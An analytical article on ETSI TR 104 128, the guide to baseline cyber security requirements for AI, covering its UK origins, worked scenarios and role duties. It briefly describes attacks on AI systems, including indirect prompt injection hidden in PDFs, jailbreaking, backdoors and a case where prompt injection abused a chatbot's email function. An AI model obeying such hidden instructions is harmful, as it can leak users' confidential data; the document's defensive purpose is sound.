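# ETSI TR 104 128: the implementation guide to the baseline cyber security requirements for AI

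## Where the guide came from and what it is a guide to

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, May 2025) is a 74-page technical report on protecting artificial intelligence systems from attack. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is based in Sophia Antipolis, France. Its committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence published the guide as a companion to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, April 2025), a 15-page specification with 72 security provisions. For each provision, the guide has a clause that explains the risk behind it, gives examples of measures that would satisfy it in four illustrative cases, and usually lists further reading.

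Both texts began as British government documents.

### The UK Code and its guide

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran a public consultation on AI security from 15 May to 9 August 2024. DSIT proposed a draft voluntary code of 12 principles and a plan to turn that code into a global standard at ETSI. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), the consultation received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the overall plan, 80% agreed with it, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

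Respondents were less sure that the draft had enough detail to improve the security of AI systems. When DSIT asked, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. Among those who explained their answer, both those who had said yes and those who had said no most often asked for more detail and for guidance on implementation. DSIT did not want to make the code prescriptive, so it put the detail into a separate guide instead of adding sub-provisions to the code. It had small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. This partly explains why the guide uses examples and adds no further rules.

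DSIT gave the job to John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos. OWASP (2025), the Open Web Application Security Project, describes him as the company's head of AI security and co-lead of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software that uses large language models (LLMs). The guide's advice refers to this list throughout.

Accounts of who reviewed the drafts differ slightly. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, credits officials at DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with reviewing each version. He mentions the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, only as a body that DSIT consulted on the code. NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, list the ICO as a third technical reviewer of the guide.

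The finished UK Code, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), came out with the UK guide on 31 January 2025. In response to the consultation, DSIT had also added a thirteenth principle to the code, on what happens to data and models at the end of a system's life, and replaced the term "data controller", which has a fixed meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian".

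Both documents then went to ETSI. DSIT had preferred ETSI to other standards bodies because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI did move quickly, announcing the specification on 23 April (ETSI, 2025) and following it with the guide within weeks. On its web page for the two British documents, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT also promised to update them to mirror ETSI's versions. According to a notice that Wired-Gov reposted in January 2026, the UK Code was still to be updated soon.

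### What ETSI changed

ETSI edited the UK guide lightly. Sotiropoulos had laid it out as a four-column table of provisions, risks, example measures and references. ETSI turned each row into a numbered clause and kept nearly all the examples in the first three principles, often word for word.

ETSI TR 104 128 describes its fraud-detection example in a way that keeps the system outside Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. The UK guide already contains this passage word for word, so it is not a European addition. Sotiropoulos knew the text would go to ETSI and presumably wrote it with European readers in mind.

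ETSI's own additions come largely from product safety. The guide has new definitions of "harm", "hazard" and "hazardous situation", and "harm" covers injury to health, damage to property or the environment, and interference with fundamental rights. A new paragraph under provision 5.1.2-4, on assessing the risks of external components, classifies anything that can lead to a hazardous situation as a risk to AI security. Under provision 5.1.2-1, on deciding whether to build an AI system, ETSI recommends ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality model for AI systems, and adds the EU's Machinery Directive to the references. In principle, these changes extend the assessment from stolen data and corrupted models to physical injury. But ETSI did not update the examples under 5.1.2-4 to match, and none of them shows how to assess a physical hazard.

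ETSI also took out some of the British references. Where Sotiropoulos told chatbot developers to train their staff on ICO and NCSC guidelines, ETSI has "national guidelines". But the replacement is patchy:

- Of the guide's 151 references, 22 are to ICO material and 25 to NCSC material, close to a third of the total.
- The glossary defines a data protection impact assessment, which is a study of the privacy risks in handling personal data, as a tool of the UK GDPR.
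- Annex A, which relates each principle to ETSI's other publications, has the column heading "CoP Principle". The letters stand for Code of Practice, and the guide's list of abbreviations omits them.

An organisation outside the UK will therefore have to find local equivalents for much of the legal reading. The technical references, such as OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), are less specific to the UK.

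ETSI's house style also led to subtler changes. Its drafting rules forbid "must", and its editors changed "may" to "can" in many places, which sometimes alters the meaning. Sotiropoulos wrote that traditional threat models "may not account for" attacks such as data poisoning. In ETSI's version, they "cannot account for" them, a much stronger claim for which ETSI gives no argument. ETSI also dropped a sentence from the UK guide, containing "must", that urged extreme care over the accounts and access an AI system receives on other systems. It kept the advice to grant as few permissions as possible.

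The guide quotes the provisions before explaining them, but at least three of the quotations differ from the specification. Provision 5.1.1-1 requires organisations to review and update their AI security training regularly, and the guide inserts "where necessary" after "updated". In 5.4.2-3, the guide has developers and operators monitor a system's internal states where "they feel" this could help, but "they feel" is not in the specification. In 5.1.2-1, the guide has "potential" risks where the specification has "associated" risks. The errors in 5.1.1-1 and 5.1.2-1 were already in the UK guide, which differed there from the UK Code, so ETSI seems to have copied the text without checking it against its own specification. Anyone who needs the exact wording of a duty should take it from the specification.

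### Reports, specifications and standards

An ETSI Technical Report (TR) gives information and advice but sets no requirements. A Technical Specification (TS) does set requirements, and the committee that wrote it approves it. A European Standard (EN) has to pass a vote of national standards organisations, which must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, but the guide is still a Technical Report. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), for example, is the Estonian edition of EN 304 223.

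In a specification or standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. DSIT had already borrowed this usage for the UK Code, where "shall" bound only those who chose to follow the code. Of the 72 provisions in the specification, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 are only recommendations. The share of requirements varies a good deal by subject. All six provisions on the supply chain contain a requirement, but four of the five on human responsibility are recommendations.

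The guide adds no requirements to those in the specification. Its examples are advice, though many are worded as instructions ("Train engineers on secure coding"). An organisation could ignore all of them and meet the specification by other means.

### Phases, principles and numbering

The specification groups its provisions under 13 principles, and the principles under five phases of an AI system's life:

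- Secure design (26 provisions): 1. raise awareness of AI security threats and risks; 2. design the system for security as well as functionality and performance; 3. evaluate the threats and manage the risks; 4. enable human responsibility.
- Secure development (31 provisions): 5. identify, track and protect assets; 6. secure the infrastructure; 7. secure the supply chain; 8. document data, models and prompts; 9. conduct appropriate testing and evaluation.
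- Secure deployment (5 provisions): 10. communicate with end-users and affected entities.
- Secure maintenance (8 provisions): 11. maintain regular security updates, patches and mitigations; 12. monitor the system's behaviour.
- Secure end of life (2 provisions): 13. dispose of data and models properly.

Nearly four-fifths of the provisions therefore sit in the two phases before deployment. The division into phases is rough, however, because some principles matter in more than one. ETSI gives the example of testing, which is listed under development but is also very important at deployment. ETSI also comments in Annex A that balancing security against performance (Principle 2) is a task for every kind of system, and that updates and patches (Principle 11) are not specific to AI.

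In provision 5.1.2-4, the 5 is the clause of the specification that holds all the provisions, the 1 is the phase (design), the 2 is the second principle in that phase, and the 4 is the fourth provision under that principle. A further decimal, as in 5.1.3-1.2, marks a sub-provision. The count of principles restarts with each phase, so Principle 9 is numbered 5.2.5. The guide numbers its own clauses in one continuous run for each principle, so it explains provision 5.1.2-4 in clause 6.2.5. In the UK Code, the same provision was numbered 2.4.

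### Roles and attacks

Most provisions name the party that has to act. A Developer is whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator deploys an AI system in its infrastructure or maintains it there. A Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data that an AI system uses. An End-user is an employee or consumer who uses the system. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that builds a model and deploys it in-house is both Developer and System Operator.

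The specification oddly defines its fifth group, Affected Entities, as people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output, presumably meaning those affected indirectly. ETSI took the definition from the UK Code. DSIT created the group after respondents complained that "end-user" left out people and technologies that AI affects but that don't use it.

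ETSI also linked two of the roles to the EU AI Act. Developers can be "providers" under the Act, and System Operators can be "deployers", or providers too if they change the system.

Data poisoning means planting malicious data in a training set to change how the model behaves. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes the model give the wrong output, without altering the model itself. In model extraction, an attacker queries a proprietary model and uses its answers to build a copy. Model inversion and inference attacks, which ETSI defines in almost the same terms, both use a model's outputs to infer sensitive information about its training data. Prompt injection uses prompts to make a model produce unintended or harmful output.

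Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a PDF. The specification's introduction lists it among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but the guide's glossary has no entry for it. In the guide's example, under provision 5.1.3-2, a chatbot that summarises documents may be open to this attack, and its developers should tell the System Operators so that the operators can introduce checks on PDFs.

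### The limits ETSI sets

ETSI wrote the guide for readers ranging from large enterprises and government departments to charities, local authorities and lone developers, and for organisations that plan to buy AI services. The guide presents its examples as neither exhaustive nor limiting, so an organisation can meet a provision with a variant of an example or a different solution. An organisation can also set aside a recommendation that does not suit its case, for instance because of the type of model it uses. Following the specification does not fulfil other legal duties, and for data protection in particular ETSI refers readers to their regulator. The guide does not cover how to verify that a system conforms to the specification.

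Misuse of AI, such as using a working model to produce misinformation or mount a cyber attack, is also outside the guide's scope, though this boundary is hard to maintain in practice. ETSI lists measures in the guide that could also reduce misuse, including human oversight, access control and rate limiting (a cap on how many requests a user can make). Under Provision 5.1.4-5, which addresses misuse directly, Developers and System Operators are to make End-users aware of prohibited uses. The guide's advice on this provision includes watermarking a model's output so that investigators can recognise it in phishing messages.

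ETSI defines "regularly" to mean as often as the system's risks and operational needs demand, from continuous, daily or weekly action where the risk is high to quarterly or annual action where it is low. Each organisation has to judge where it falls in that range.

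## How the worked examples turn a provision into practice

ETSI TR 104 128 gives one to three example measures for nearly every provision. Each measure begins with a general instruction, followed by a short entry for each of four scenarios.

The scenario entries hold most of the practical content, since the general instruction often just rewords the provision. Provision 5.2.2-4, for example, requires Developers and System Operators to publish a policy on how people can report vulnerabilities, and the general instruction is to develop and publish one. In the scenario entries, the chatbot's developers use an NCSC toolkit to write their policy, the fraud detection company follows an ISO standard, and the open-access team puts a contact email on its website and promises to respond within 48 hours.

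### The four scenarios

- Chatbot app: an organisation builds a chatbot on another company's LLM, which it reaches through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). It could be a large enterprise answering routine customer questions, a small retailer recommending products and tracking orders, a hospital giving general health advice and booking appointments, or a local council that advises on planning applications and handles them.
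- Fraud detection: a mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model, trains it further on additional data and hosts it as a system for spotting fraudulent payments.
- LLM platform: a tech company develops a model that handles text, audio and images, and sells access to it through an API.
- Open-access LLM: a small organisation develops an LLM for legal work and contract negotiation, plans to release it openly and hopes to earn money from support agreements. In two variants, a law firm combines the open model with its confidential casework, and a rural development organisation advises farmers on crops and pests.

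The scenarios differ mainly in how much of the model the organisation controls. The chatbot's developers write the prompts and choose the documents for a model that somebody else runs. The platform company controls its model entirely, while the open-access team loses control of each copy that someone downloads.

ETSI makes little use of the variants. The hospital, the council and the farmers do not appear after the introduction, whereas a hiring chatbot that is not on the list appears several times. Under 5.1.3-1.3, on choosing controls according to risk, ETSI uses it to show how much a system's use matters, rating indirect prompt injection and bias as high risks for a recruitment chatbot but low risks for one that summarises internal documents. The council would have to work out its own rating, but the recruitment rating is probably the better guide because the council's chatbot handles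 applications from the public.

### Four incident plans for one provision

Provision 5.2.2-5 requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain a plan for managing incidents in an AI system and another for recovering from them. ETSI identifies the risk as slow recovery, with long downtime or a model that performs badly. Its general measure is a plan for AI-specific events such as data poisoning, with steps for returning to a known good state and checking that the model is intact.

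If malicious inputs make the chatbot respond inappropriately, its developers plan to isolate those queries and tighten the input checks. If the outside LLM fails or becomes unreliable, they plan to switch to a backup provider they have already connected or to their own model. If neither is available, the chatbot falls back on scripted messages or simple rules.

At the fraud detection company, a 20% spike in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and goes back to an earlier version of the model. It also notifies other teams and adds stricter validation checks.

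The platform company plans for misuse, overload and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety limits). It temporarily restricts access, deploys a backup model and audits how customers have been using the service. The open-access team, which accepts data from its community, halts all contributions when someone reports poisoning. It then validates its datasets, restores an earlier version and runs automated tests before releasing it again.

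These useful differences follow from who controls what. The chatbot's developers can't roll back a model they don't own, so they need a second supplier. The fraud team can roll back, but only if it has kept a version from before the poisoning. Under 5.2.1-3.1, ETSI warns that restoring a good state may be impossible and that the organisation may then have to train a new model. In the example under 5.2.1-3, the fraud team uses manual processes in the meantime.

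The 20% trigger is less helpful than it looks because ETSI gives no baseline or time period for it, and a real wave of fraud would also set it off. The provision requires organisations to test their plans, but none of the four entries shows a rehearsal. The closest thing in the guide is a reference, under 5.2.1-3, to a tabletop exercise run by the US cyber security agency CISA.

### The fraud detector from design to deletion

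The fraud detector is the most continuous of the four examples, although ETSI spreads it over many clauses. It begins with 5.1.2-1, on deciding whether to build an AI system. Where the company needs to explain its decisions, ETSI advises a simpler model, such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), over a deep neural network. Under 5.1.4-1, the company adds SHAP and LIME, two techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, so that human operators can understand a result and intervene.

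This openness conflicts with a later recommendation. Under 5.2.5-4, Developers should check that outputs do not let System Operators or End-users reverse engineer the model. In ETSI's example, the fraud company replaces explicit results with broad risk categories to obscure the model's logic. ETSI doesn't discuss the trade-off, but the company could perhaps show the factors to its own reviewers and only the category to customers.

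The most debatable example comes under 5.2.3-2, which requires System Operators to be able to justify, in documentation, any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model. The company finds a fraud detection model on a public hub that produces fewer false positives (legitimate payments flagged as fraud) than any other. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't supply more details. The company decides to switch because fewer false positives would set it apart in the market, and it records the decision along with comparisons against other models.

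Three sets of safeguards follow. Under 5.2.3-2.1 the company:

- scans the model for serialization attacks, in which a saved model file contains code that runs when someone loads it;
- tests how well the model withstands adversarial inputs, and checks legal and regulatory compliance;
- tries the model on low-risk cases first, monitors it closely, and contracts former members of the model's development team to help with testing.

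Under 5.2.3-2.2, customers in the first stage of the rollout receive an accessible document explaining which model was chosen, why it was chosen and what the safeguards are, with an invitation to report suspicious behaviour.

Taken alone, provision 5.2.3-2 is closer to a requirement that paperwork can satisfy than to sound risk management. The specification's example of a justification is that no other supplier existed, but in the guide's example other suppliers did exist, and the justification is a commercial advantage. If that is enough, a company could probably justify almost any model it wanted to use.

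The two sub-provisions make the requirement much stronger by obliging the company to assess the risk, put controls in place and tell its users. A vendor that has to admit to customers that it can't document its model has some reason to look for another model. A trial on low-risk cases is also a sensible way to find out how an unfamiliar model behaves.

Under 5.1.3-1.3, the same company ranks poisoning, backdoors and evasion attacks as high priorities. The most worrying possibility is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a chosen trigger, such as a certain pattern of payments. The file scan checks for malicious code and the robustness test checks for inputs that fool the model, but neither is likely to find a trigger that only the attacker knows. Without records of the training data, the company also can't trace where a backdoor might have come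 from. The former developers might be able to help, though it is odd that they can be hired when the developer had nothing more to offer.

ETSI also does not say what result would make the company reject the model. The example would be much more convincing if it did, such as a failed scan or a set number of missed frauds in the trial. As written, it shows a company managing the consequences of a decision it has already made. An organisation that copies the example should decide before testing what results would make it reject a model.

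Once the detector is running, the company watches which inputs matter most to its decisions (5.4.2-3). If location suddenly matters less, the cause could be drift (a change in the data or in the model's behaviour over time) or tampering by fraudsters. Under 5.4.2-4, ETSI adds a likely mechanism, in which fraudsters hide their location with VPNs and proxies and a model that keeps learning from new transactions gradually relies less on location. The company also runs statistical tests for shifts in the pattern of transactions. This is one of the guide's better examples because it names a signal, explains what the signal could mean and fits the type of model.

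The Data Custodian becomes involved at the end. If the company wants to transfer the training data or the model to someone else, it needs the Data Custodian's active approval before it transfers or deletes anything (5.5.1-1). If it shuts the system down, it securely deletes all historical transaction data, model weights and configurations, and the Data Custodian validates the deletion (5.5.1-2). However, the company has to keep its transaction logs for as long as financial regulations require (5.4.2-1). ETSI does not explain what happens to logs still within that period when the system shuts down, and a company would have to exempt them from the deletion.

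### How the examples scale down

The open-access team is the guide's example of a small organisation, and it mostly replaces formal processes with tools it already has. Under 5.1.2-1, ETSI considers a full risk management framework "not applicable" to a team this small, so the team uses a wiki page to describe how it assesses risks. It draws its threat models with reusable templates and free software, and asks suppliers to fill in a simple self-assessment checklist. People who contribute training data must include a form with each contribution that gives the web address and time of collection. The team does some of its own red teaming (attacking the model to find weaknesses) and invites experts from the open-source community to join in.

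ETSI TR 104 128 also suggests that small chatbot businesses use coding standards, code reviews and mentoring as their security training. They can log important developments for knowledge-sharing sessions, whereas a larger organisation would review its training material at least once a year.

In these cases "not applicable" refers to a measure, and the provision still applies. A team of three must still document an assessment under provision 5.1.2-1, and can do so on the wiki page. Elsewhere ETSI uses the phrase because of what the system does. For instance, the chatbot's developers release no model, so they have no model files to publish cryptographic hashes for (5.2.4-1.2).

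At least one of these exemptions looks like a mistake. Under 5.2.2-2, ETSI marks rate limits and API gateways as not applicable to the open-access team, presumably because its users run the model themselves. But under 5.1.4-2, the same team offers an API that answers legal queries with references. If outside customers use that API, the requirement to protect it applies.

The bigger problem is that the examples tie effort to the size of the organisation, although the risk depends at least as much on how the AI is used. A law firm that feeds confidential casework into an open model needs careful testing however few people built the model. Community testing costs little but depends on volunteers, and ETSI recommends paid outside experts only if resources allow. In one place, the guide sets too demanding a task for a small team. Under 5.4.2-3, the team tracks shifts in the model's attention weights,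 part of its internal workings, to find out how contributed data introduces bias. This is specialised work, and the guide doesn't explain how a small team would do it.

### Figures, blanks and pointers

The guide gives few specific numbers, and each applies to a particular scenario or measure. They are still among its most practical parts because they give an organisation a starting point.

| Subject | Figure in the guide | Provision |
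|---|---|---|
| Scanning third-party components | Daily, as an example | 5.2.3-1 |
| Patching vulnerabilities (chatbot) | Critical: 48 hours; moderate: 14 days; low-risk: 30 days | 5.2.3-1 |
| Patching packages and containers (chatbot) | Weekly | 5.4.1-1 |
| Notice of a model update | At least one month, with a preview of at least a month | 5.2.3-4 |
| Keeping chat metadata logs (chatbot) | One year | 5.4.2-1 |
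| Keeping contribution logs (open-access LLM) | Six months | 5.4.2-1 |
| Keeping transaction logs (fraud detection) | "X years" | 5.4.2-1 |
| Limiting API use (LLM platform) | "X requests per minute" for each user | 5.2.2-2 |

ETSI does not explain how it arrived at these figures, and some of them conflict. A company can't give a month's notice of a model update and also fix a critical flaw in the model within 48 hours. ETSI makes no exception for emergencies, though the specification itself requires only that users be told of an update beforehand, so a shorter notice would be enough. Six months also seems a short time to keep the open-access team's logs of training contributions. According to provision 5.2.4-2, developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all, and by then the logs they need may be gone.

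The two blanks are partly understandable, because retention rules vary between countries and a sensible request limit depends on the model and its customers. But a small company looking for a number will find only the letter X. ETSI could have explained how to choose the request limit, for example by estimating how many queries an attacker would need to copy the model.

Many entries only refer the reader to another scenario. For the LLM platform, 18 entries consist of nothing else, typically "Similar approach as in the Fraud Detection example". This is reasonable where the task is the same, such as keeping an inventory of models. It works less well under 5.2.2-6, on contracts with cloud providers. The chatbot scenario has a proper example, in which the developers leave an LLM provider that refuses to put commitments on encryption, data retention and retraining into the contract. The fraud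 company gets only a short instruction to review and validate the cloud provider's documentation. The entries for the LLM platform and the open-access team refer back to that instruction, even though a company that trains a large model on rented hardware has much more at stake.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that can act on its own, usually by operating other software. ETSI defines "agentic systems" in the guide's glossary and notes the "huge potential and interest" in them, but none of the four scenarios involves an agent. The guide's advice relevant to agents is in two places.

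Provision 5.1.2-6 requires Developers and System Operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risks of those permissions. ETSI explains that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can manipulate it. For a chatbot connected to a booking system, ETSI suggests asking what would happen if the chatbot used its connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. It also suggests listing every permission and having a security specialist work out what harm the chatbot could do with them. This is good advice that a small organisation could follow in an afternoon.

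The other provision, 5.1.4-1, covers human oversight and is only a recommendation. ETSI distinguishes two ways of providing this oversight. A chatbot that books appointments or orders office supplies can act first, and a person can cancel the action afterwards, because a mistake would do low to moderate damage. When the chatbot puts together personalised packages for customers, the legal and reputational risks are high, so a person has to approve each package before release. The distinction is sound, but cancelling works only for actions that someone can undo, and an email containing confidential data can't be taken back once the agent has sent it.

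Logging is a more serious gap. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions, which would include what an agent does. Yet the chatbot's entry lists only metadata such as timestamps, session numbers and response times, and the other three entries don't mention actions on outside systems. An investigator could hardly use such logs to reconstruct what an agent had done in somebody's mailbox. The guide also has no example of several agents working together.

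By August 2026 the NCSC was urging organisations to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The guide covers oversight and access control in outline. It mentions sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment) for purposes such as testing an undocumented library or containing an outdated model, but never for an agent.

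Since the guide, ETSI has published more on generative AI but little on agents. In January 2026 it announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that would apply the principles of the European Standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) came out the same month. It has sections on prompt injection, hallucinations, malicious code, deepfakes and other harms, but none on agents. A note in its introduction describes agentic AI as an evolution of generative AI, to which the same harms and mitigations are relevant. That is true of prompt injection, but the note omits the risks of giving a system permission to act.

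In July 2026 ETSI's *TC SAI* page, the home page of the committee behind the guide, showed four publications, including documents on incident reporting and on the security of AI computing platforms. None of the titles mentioned agents, but the programme for ETSI's security conference in October 2026 included a 20-minute talk by the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, on the European Standard as a baseline for addressing agentic AI. The committee may therefore intend to extend the existing provisions to agents before it writes separate ones, in which case organisations will need new worked examples more than new rules.

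## How duties fall on developers, system operators and data custodians

The duties come from the wording of each provision, which usually names one or more roles. ETSI's guide has no table of who has to do what, and it sorts its examples by type of system, so a chatbot entry may mix work for the people who write the chatbot with work for the people who run it. In the specification, 12 of the 13 principles also have a line stating whom they "primarily" apply to, but the guide leaves these lines out and doesn't define a Developer or a System Operator.

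The lines that name roles are of limited help because eleven of the twelve name both Developers and System Operators. The twelfth, for Principle 8 on documentation, names only Developers. Principle 10, on communication with End-users, has no such line. An organisation therefore has to work out which roles it holds and then read the provisions one by one.

*Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary of the UK Code by the law firm Lewis Silkin, marks duties D for Developer, SO for System Operator, or both, for quick reference. But one line merges the required security test with the recommendation to use independent testers, so the summary can't replace the provisions.

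### The roles in the chatbot scenario

A retailer that builds a shopping chatbot on another company's LLM and runs it on its own website is a Developer because it creates the system and a System Operator because it deploys it. The LLM's supplier is also a Developer and, since it hosts the model, presumably a System Operator too. If the chatbot looks up answers in product documents or order records, whoever controls that data is a Data Custodian. The supplier will have its own Data Custodians for the training data.

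As a Developer, the retailer keeps its system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) under version control and records which documents the chatbot retrieves (5.1.2-3). As a System Operator, it logs what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1) and tells shoppers how it will use their data (5.3.1-1). It must also assess the supplier before relying on it (5.1.2-7). The supplier must test the model before release (5.2.5-1) and explain what happens to the data it receives (5.3.1-1).

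Duties to pass information from Developer to System Operator still apply when one firm is both. Under 5.4.1-3, for example, ETSI has the chatbot's internal operators try new releases in a test environment. This makes sense in a firm with separate development and operations teams, but where one person does both jobs, a written record is probably enough.

It is less clear whether the retailer is a System Operator or an End-user in relation to its supplier. Under 5.4.1-3, which covers help for System Operators, the LLM platform offers its customers a quarterly beta programme. Under 5.2.3-4, which covers notice to End-users, it offers what seem to be the same customers a test version before an update. The classification matters because notifying End-users is a requirement, while helping System Operators is only a recommendation.

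DSIT's UK Code had a second table that assigned roles to common types of organisation, but ETSI dropped it. The table classed an organisation that creates AI for in-house use as a Developer only, although the code's own definitions would also make it a System Operator. But the table helped with a case that the specification leaves open, a company that subscribes to a hosted chatbot and installs nothing. On a strict reading, that company is not a System Operator, because it deploys nothing in its own infrastructure. DSIT treated organisations that only use third-party AI components as likely System Operators. That reading is safer, because otherwise the company would owe its own staff nothing under most of the provisions.

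### How many duties each role has

Developers have duties under 52 of the 72 provisions, and 34 of those contain a "shall". System Operators have duties under 43, of which 32 contain a "shall". Data Custodians have duties under five, all of which contain a "shall". These totals could shift by one or two because some provisions don't specify who has to act. For instance, provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling whenever a setting changes but names no role. The counts are the same for the European Standard.

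| Role | Typical requirements | Typical recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep an audit trail (5.1.2-3); use separate environments for development (5.2.2-3); record the sources of public training data (5.2.4-2); test before release (5.2.5-1); supply patches where possible (5.4.1-1) | Make outputs easy to assess (5.1.4-2); share test findings (5.2.5-3); retest after major updates (5.4.1-2) |
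| System Operator | Plan for disaster recovery (5.2.1-3); justify poorly documented components (5.2.3-2); test before deployment (5.2.5-2); explain limitations to End-users (5.3.1-2.1); log actions (5.4.2-1) | Be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1); analyse logs (5.4.2-2) |
| Data Custodian | Check that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its data (5.1.2-5); keep an inventory (5.2.1-1); protect sensitive data (5.2.1-4); check and clean data (5.2.1-4.1) | None |

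Thirty-two provisions involve both Developers and System Operators. Some use "and/or", including the one on assessing whether to build a system (5.1.2-1), so each party could assume that the other will do the work. If the two are separate companies, they should settle who is responsible in their contract.

The contract should also cover test results. A System Operator has to test a system before deploying it, with support from the Developer (5.2.5-2), but it is only recommended that the Developer share its own findings (5.2.5-3). Similarly, the Developer has to keep design documentation, but passing it on is only recommended (5.2.4-1).

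End-users have one duty, to help protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4). ETSI's examples are encryption, access controls and monitoring, none of which an ordinary consumer could set up. The closest thing to usable advice is in 5.1.4-5, where a chatbot that summarises documents warns users not to upload classified internal documents.

### The Data Custodian

Ten provisions name the Data Custodian, but only 5.1.2-5 is addressed to the custodian alone. Four others impose duties that custodians share with Developers and System Operators. In the remaining five, the other roles are to consult, inform or involve the custodian.

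The lines under the principles that list who is responsible are unreliable for data custodians. Principle 7, on the supply chain, lists custodians, but none of its six provisions mentions them. Principle 13, on disposal, omits them, although both its provisions require others to involve them. Principle 2 also omits them, so a custodian who read only the principles marked for the role would miss provision 5.1.2-5, the most important one for custodians.

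That provision requires the custodian to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data "it was trained on". This wording fits the fraud detector well but fits the chatbot poorly, because the retailer's custodian can't know what the supplier trained the LLM on, and the sensitive material is mostly in the documents that the chatbot retrieves. In its chatbot entry, ETSI sensibly has the custodian review the chatbot's uses and the access policies instead.

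Under 5.1.4-4, Developers should verify that they have built in the security controls "specified by the Data Custodian", but no provision requires or recommends that the custodian specify any. An organisation could fill this gap by having the custodian write down the controls during the design discussions that 5.1.2-1.1 requires.

The guide makes the custodian more of a gatekeeper than the specification does:

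- At the fraud detection company, the custodian signs off the features (the inputs a model uses, such as location) when they involve personal data.
- At the LLM platform, a board that includes legal and data protection experts signs off the custodian's review.
- The specification only requires others to "involve" custodians in transfers and deletions, whereas the chatbot and fraud detection examples require their approval.

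Approval is an improvement because it lets the custodian say no. However, ETSI also expects custodians to balance risks to data against business needs, and it doesn't explain what happens when a custodian refuses.

In the open-access team, one member serves as "acting" custodian and works with the others on data protection impact assessments. That person may well be reviewing their own work. The arrangement is still worth having because it produces a written assessment, but it would be better if someone other than the person who collected the data were acting custodian.

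The data custodian role works less well when the custodian is outside the organisation. ETSI notes that a system can have several custodians because some of its data may come from public databases. But the owner of a public database can't judge the intended use of a system they don't know about, so the organisation will have to rely on its own checks of the source.

### How a warning about PDFs passes between roles

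The guide's chatbot examples show, across several clauses, what happens when a Developer can't remove a risk. For the chatbot that summarises documents, the Developers first warn System Operators about instructions hidden in PDFs (5.1.3-2). They then test for the attack before release and add it to the annual penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into the system (5.2.5-1). They should then give the System Operators the results and their planned fixes (5.2.5-3).

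System Operators also have to pass the warning on to End-users, but the chatbot entry under 5.1.3-2 doesn't show how. The guide's only notice about file types, under 5.3.1-2.2, is for a different chatbot, used for hiring. After a security patch, this chatbot accepts PDFs but no longer Word documents, and its operator explains the change to staff. The patch may stop other attacks, but it doesn't block the route described in the earlier example.

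A second, more useful notice in the same entry informs users that the operator has switched off the chatbot's email function. The operator did this because attackers had used prompt injection to abuse the function. A hidden instruction might still get through, but it could no longer make the chatbot send confidential data by email.

ETSI doesn't discuss how much to tell the public about the risks. Provision 5.1.3-2 recommends detailed descriptions, which suit a company's own staff but could help attackers if they appeared on a retailer's website. For shoppers, a short warning about files from unknown senders would probably be enough.

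The Data Custodian is missing from these examples. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires all three roles to check and clean data and inputs, but the guide's chatbot entry covers only users' typed prompts. If a chatbot draws on a shared document store, the person who controls the store is well placed to keep a malicious PDF out of it. An organisation that follows the guide should also have that person check the documents.

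### Providers, deployers, controllers and processors

ETSI says only that Developers and System Operators "can be" providers and deployers under the EU AI Act, so the roles don't always match. A Developer can be a provider when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. A company that trains a model and abandons it is therefore a Developer but not, on that basis, a provider. ETSI doesn't say how large a change to a system turns its operator into a provider, so the operator has to consult the Act for that.

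These roles correspond even less closely to those in data protection law. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. ETSI notes that an organisation can be a controller, joint controller or processor, depending on its part in creating and setting up the system, but doesn't match these positions to particular roles.

An organisation has to work out whether it is a controller or a processor in law separately from its role in the specification. A Data Custodian can be a single employee, and the role also covers data that isn't personal, such as product manuals. The retailer as a company would probably be the controller of its customers' order records, even if one manager acted as custodian. The LLM supplier would be a Developer in either case, but it would probably be a processor if it only answered the retailer's queries,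 and a controller if it also used the conversations to train models for its own purposes.

### Open-source developers

According to the specification, some provisions for Developers are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models. ETSI doesn't say which ones and refers readers to the guide for more on different types of system, but the guide doesn't list them either. It marks five measures as not applicable to the open-access team, but three of these exemptions are based on the team's size, and the other two are the doubtful exemptions for rate limits and API gateways.

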